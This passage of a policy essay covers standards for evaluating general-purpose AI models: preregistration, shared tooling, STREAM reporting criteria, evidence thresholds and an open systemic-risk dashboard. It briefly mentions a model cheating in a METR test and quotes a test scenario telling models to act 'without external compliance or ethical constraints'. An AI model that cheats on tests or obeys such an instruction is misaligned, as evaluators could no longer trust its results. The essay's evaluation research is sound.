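Evaluators can standardise how much effort they spend looking for a good prompt. A protocol could give each model the same number of prompt variations, practice questions and tokens. The search would not be perfectly equal, because an evaluator might know one model better than another. Requiring developers to disclose the prompt format that works best for their model would help.

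If the regulator instead wants to know what ordinary customers get from each model, it should use the prompts customers write and the product's normal settings. The right prompts therefore depend on the purpose of the test, so a standard has to state that purpose before prescribing prompts.

### The procedure

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organises its advice into four stages that cover the whole procedure: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Some suggestions apply to benchmarks, some to uplift studies and some to many kinds of evaluation. The suggestions include registering the analysis in advance, specifying how evaluators prompt the model and how much computing power they use, and giving a baseline for comparison.

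Preregistration is probably the most useful of these for a regulator. A developer that could decide how to count cheating after seeing the results, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, would be tempted to choose the most convenient rule. The Network describes a form of preregistration in which evaluators register the analysis and also draft and approve the report of results before they start setting up the model for testing.

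Evaluators risk sticking to a bad plan. If they register a limit of ten minutes per task and then find that the model needs eleven, following the plan would produce a misleading failure. A sensible standard would let them change the limit if they reported the results under both limits and explained the change.

Uplift studies would benefit from common tasks too. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and documents solutions that include standardised task libraries and versioned infrastructure for running the studies. With a shared library, a team planning a new wet-lab trial could reuse the tasks from the 2025 trial, and readers could compare the two more directly. The new participants would still need to resemble the old ones, since a group of biology graduates could do better on the same tasks even if the model were no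 better.

Shared software standardises the more mechanical parts of a test. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, send questions to models, handle errors and keep logs. METR's Task Standard gives agent tasks a common format, so that one group can run another's tasks without rebuilding them. These tools save small evaluators a lot of engineering and make results easier to repeat. Evaluators still choose the prompts, and a shared tool can spread mistakes. If five institutes used a common tool that cut off long answers, all five might report the same low score, and readers could wrongly take the agreement as evidence that the score was correct.

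### The report

A standard report format lets readers see how evaluators ran a test without requiring them all to run the same test. The most detailed proposal for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

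STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, so if a language model graded the test and the baseline was human, for example, 23 of the 28 criteria would apply to the report.

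For full credit on one criterion, evaluators must report which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before running the test. In an example supplied with the standard, evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting, because novices score 60%. A higher score would be minor evidence of the skill and would require more testing. Without such a statement, a developer could see a score of 65% and then decide that 70% was the worrying level.

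Other criteria would reveal changes that readers might miss. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed an existing test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change could wrongly compare o3's score with earlier ones.

Under STREAM, a developer may also leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. This is practical, but it depends on the body having time to read the material properly.

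McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A highly flawed test can meet every criterion if the report describes it fully, so nobody should use the result to judge whether a model is safe. The total can also mislead, because a report could satisfy 22 of 23 criteria (96%) but omit whether the model's safeguards were on, which might be the one fact a reader needs to interpret a low score on the test. A regulator that adopted STREAM should make a few such criteria compulsory.

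Other reporting proposals compete with STREAM. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation, including who did it, what resources they could use and who reviewed the work. *EvalCards* (2025) asks for details such as which languages the evaluators tested, because a developer's claim that a model is multilingual doesn't specify them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state their aims and the context of use, such as whether a test represents a typical user or a malicious one. These proposals are mostly compatible, but a developer with a free choice could pick the one that required the least disclosure. A regulator could combine STREAM's questions about the test with the *Audit Cards* questions about the evaluator.

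### The level of evidence

Even a fully reported result does not settle how much evidence is enough. A regulator could set a common level, for example by requiring developers to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts at a specified attack. That would take 59 attempts with no successes, and lowering the limit to 1% would take 299. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the total would rise from about six billion tokens to about 30 billion.

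A common level of testing effort would stop developers from deciding for themselves that ten failed attempts were enough. But it would waste money on weak models and might still be too low for the most capable ones. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators lack a method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Without one, their rules may protect people too little or burden developers too much.

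Statisticians can calculate how many attempts a given limit requires, but whether the limit should be 5% or 1% depends on how much harm the attack would do and how much risk the public should accept. A technical committee would be the wrong body to decide this, particularly if many of its members worked for developers.

### An attempt to put the pieces together

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a small team can test many models for systemic risks using public materials. The team sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code of Practice's four main risks: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They used software built on Inspect to test 18 models from nine developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The code, data and results are public.

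The software first gave each model the original items. These results served only for reference, because the items might have been in the models' training data. The software then varied each item in four ways: it reworded the request, switched between formal and casual language, reframed the request (for example as "How would one do this?"), or asked the model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, it placed the request in an invented workplace scenario with instructions and documents, which another language model had written. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer.

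The scenarios considerably changed how the models compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87 on the original items and 93 in the scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52, so the gap between them grew from 15 points to more than 40. A standard that required the original wording would have missed most of this difference.

A standard that required only an average score would hide differences in models' worst-case behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but when each item counts only the model's worst response across the varied versions, Llama scores 36 and Gemma 50. All 18 models score lower on this measure, by between about 15 and 37 points. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that answered safely 90% of the time in each of five independent conditions would answer safely in all five only 59% of the time. The worst-case figure is still better for judging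 misuse, because an attacker can try several wordings.

The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count. If s is the safety score, c is a capability score out of 100 and w is the weight given to capability, then

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, and a weak model has 65 and 20. The strong model looks safer, by 80 to 65, if capability has no weight, but the weak model looks safer, by about 72 to 63, if the capability weight w is 0.5. The test results are the same in both cases, so the choice of ranking depends on whether a regulator is more worried about how likely a model is to do something harmful or about how much damage it could do. Emmerson and colleagues sensibly leave that choice visible.

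### How well the automatic grading worked

Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers that needed a rubric. To check their grading, two people independently graded a sample of about 95 responses. Agreement was measured with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 between the two human graders, 0.78 between GPT-5.6 Luna and the human graders, and 0.79 between Sonnet and the human graders, so the models agreed with the human graders nearly as well as the human graders agreed with each other.

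The result is less convincing for individual risks. The loss-of-control sample contained only five responses, so perfect agreement there is weak evidence. On manipulation, which had about 50 responses, the models' agreement with people fell to 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the two people. Sonnet also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. If it tended to refuse the most harmful ones, its agreement figure leaves out the cases that matter most. A standard for automatic grading should require evaluators to report the grader's refusals and have people grade those responses.

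Rewriting the items caused more trouble. A person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation requests, only half of the items with new wording or a new register did. In the paper's example scenario, the invented instructions tell the model to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", even though the team had told the scenario-writing model to leave out rules about conduct. A tested model that obeyed may have been responding partly to that instruction.

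Emmerson and colleagues say the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. It covers the risks unevenly, experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk, and models can change after the test. Readers may miss these limits. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. A standard report for the public should therefore put the main limitation next to the score.

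### Who would write the standards

Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce of independent researchers to maintain evaluation standards and update them as models and risks change. They wanted the standards to promote internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code of Practice now requires the first three. Portability means that different organisations can run the same evaluation on their own equipment without much extra work. It deserves more attention than it has received, because the AI Office and its appointed experts may need to repeat a developer's test.

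The taskforce could sit within either of two bodies that the AI Act created. The scientific panel already has the job of helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models. The advisory forum has a permanent member from CEN, a European standards body that cooperates formally with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so it would offer a route to international standards. The panel seems better suited to rules that need frequent revision, and the forum to the few that are stable enough to become formal standards.

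Formal standards matter because of their legal effect. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, a separate category from general-purpose models. A weak harmonised standard for model evaluations could be worse than none, because it would make a poor test harder for the AI Office to challenge.

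Governments and developers have also worked on less formal guidance. The Network published a list of practices that its members agreed on, along with open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, started documenting its members' common practices in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers' involvement is useful because they know which procedures are workable, but they also have an interest in a standard that their current models would pass.

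A NIST report (2026) lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where people have called for AI standards most urgently. It also gives examples of how to evaluate a standard's effects, which would be good practice here. Before making a procedure compulsory, a regulator could have several institutes test the same model with and without it. If the procedure didn't bring their scores closer together, the standard would add paperwork with little benefit.

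### Is it too early?

Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back a young field. If a formal standard had named SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI recommended and soon abandoned, developers might have had to keep using it while a committee agreed on a replacement.

A compulsory test also gives developers a reason to train towards it or to choose the version of a model that gets the most favourable score. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular general benchmarks. In a danger test, developers would be tempted to report the variant with the lowest score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally capable variants, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. The lowest score will on average be about three points below the models' true level. A reporting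 standard can address this by requiring developers to report the scores of every variant they tested.

Keeping test items private makes it harder to train models on them, but only if few organisations hold them. If each of 30 organisations has a 2% chance of leaking the items in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. With five organisations, it is about 10%. Evaluators also need to stop the developer from keeping the items it sees during a test.

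*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, suggests letting others check secret tests for faults by sharing them privately with other developers, governments and external evaluators, and perhaps by publishing a small, roughly random subset with transcripts. If outsiders found faults in six of 30 published questions, they could estimate that between about 10% and 37% of the whole set was faulty, which would give the owner enough reason to check the rest. The owner would also need to replace the published questions, and a trusted reviewer would still need to check anything too dangerous to publish.

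Revising tests on a schedule deals with ageing but makes results from different years harder to compare. A new model's 55% on this year's test can't be compared directly with an older model's 70% on last year's easier one. If evaluators also run the older model on the new test and it scores 40%, they can see that the newer model is better. A standard should require evaluators to rerun older models in this way, which means developers must keep those models available to them. The Network also recommends numbering each version of a test so that readers can distinguish a small correction from a change in design.

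Standardisation could help or hurt small organisations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that common evaluations would reduce companies' costs across borders and help new firms enter the market, even if one country required the tests and another left them voluntary. That is plausible when several governments would otherwise demand separate tests. But a standard that required 299 attempts at a long cyberattack would exclude many university groups and non-profits. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations can count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. In the meantime, a regulator could require the expensive tests only from developers and let smaller evaluators publish narrower ones that follow the same reporting rules.

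The best reply to the argument about timing is to standardise the process and leave the content open. A process standard would require a developer to define the threat, justify its choice of test, register the analysis, check the graders and report the limits, but it wouldn't name any benchmark. Such rules could last for years while the tests changed every few months. ISO 13485, a standard of this kind for medical devices, sets requirements for how a manufacturer manages quality but doesn't specify the design of a pacemaker.

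Process standards are also easier to satisfy without testing a model rigorously. A developer could complete every step, still choose a test that is too easy, and justify that choice in a way that sounds reasonable to anyone outside the field.
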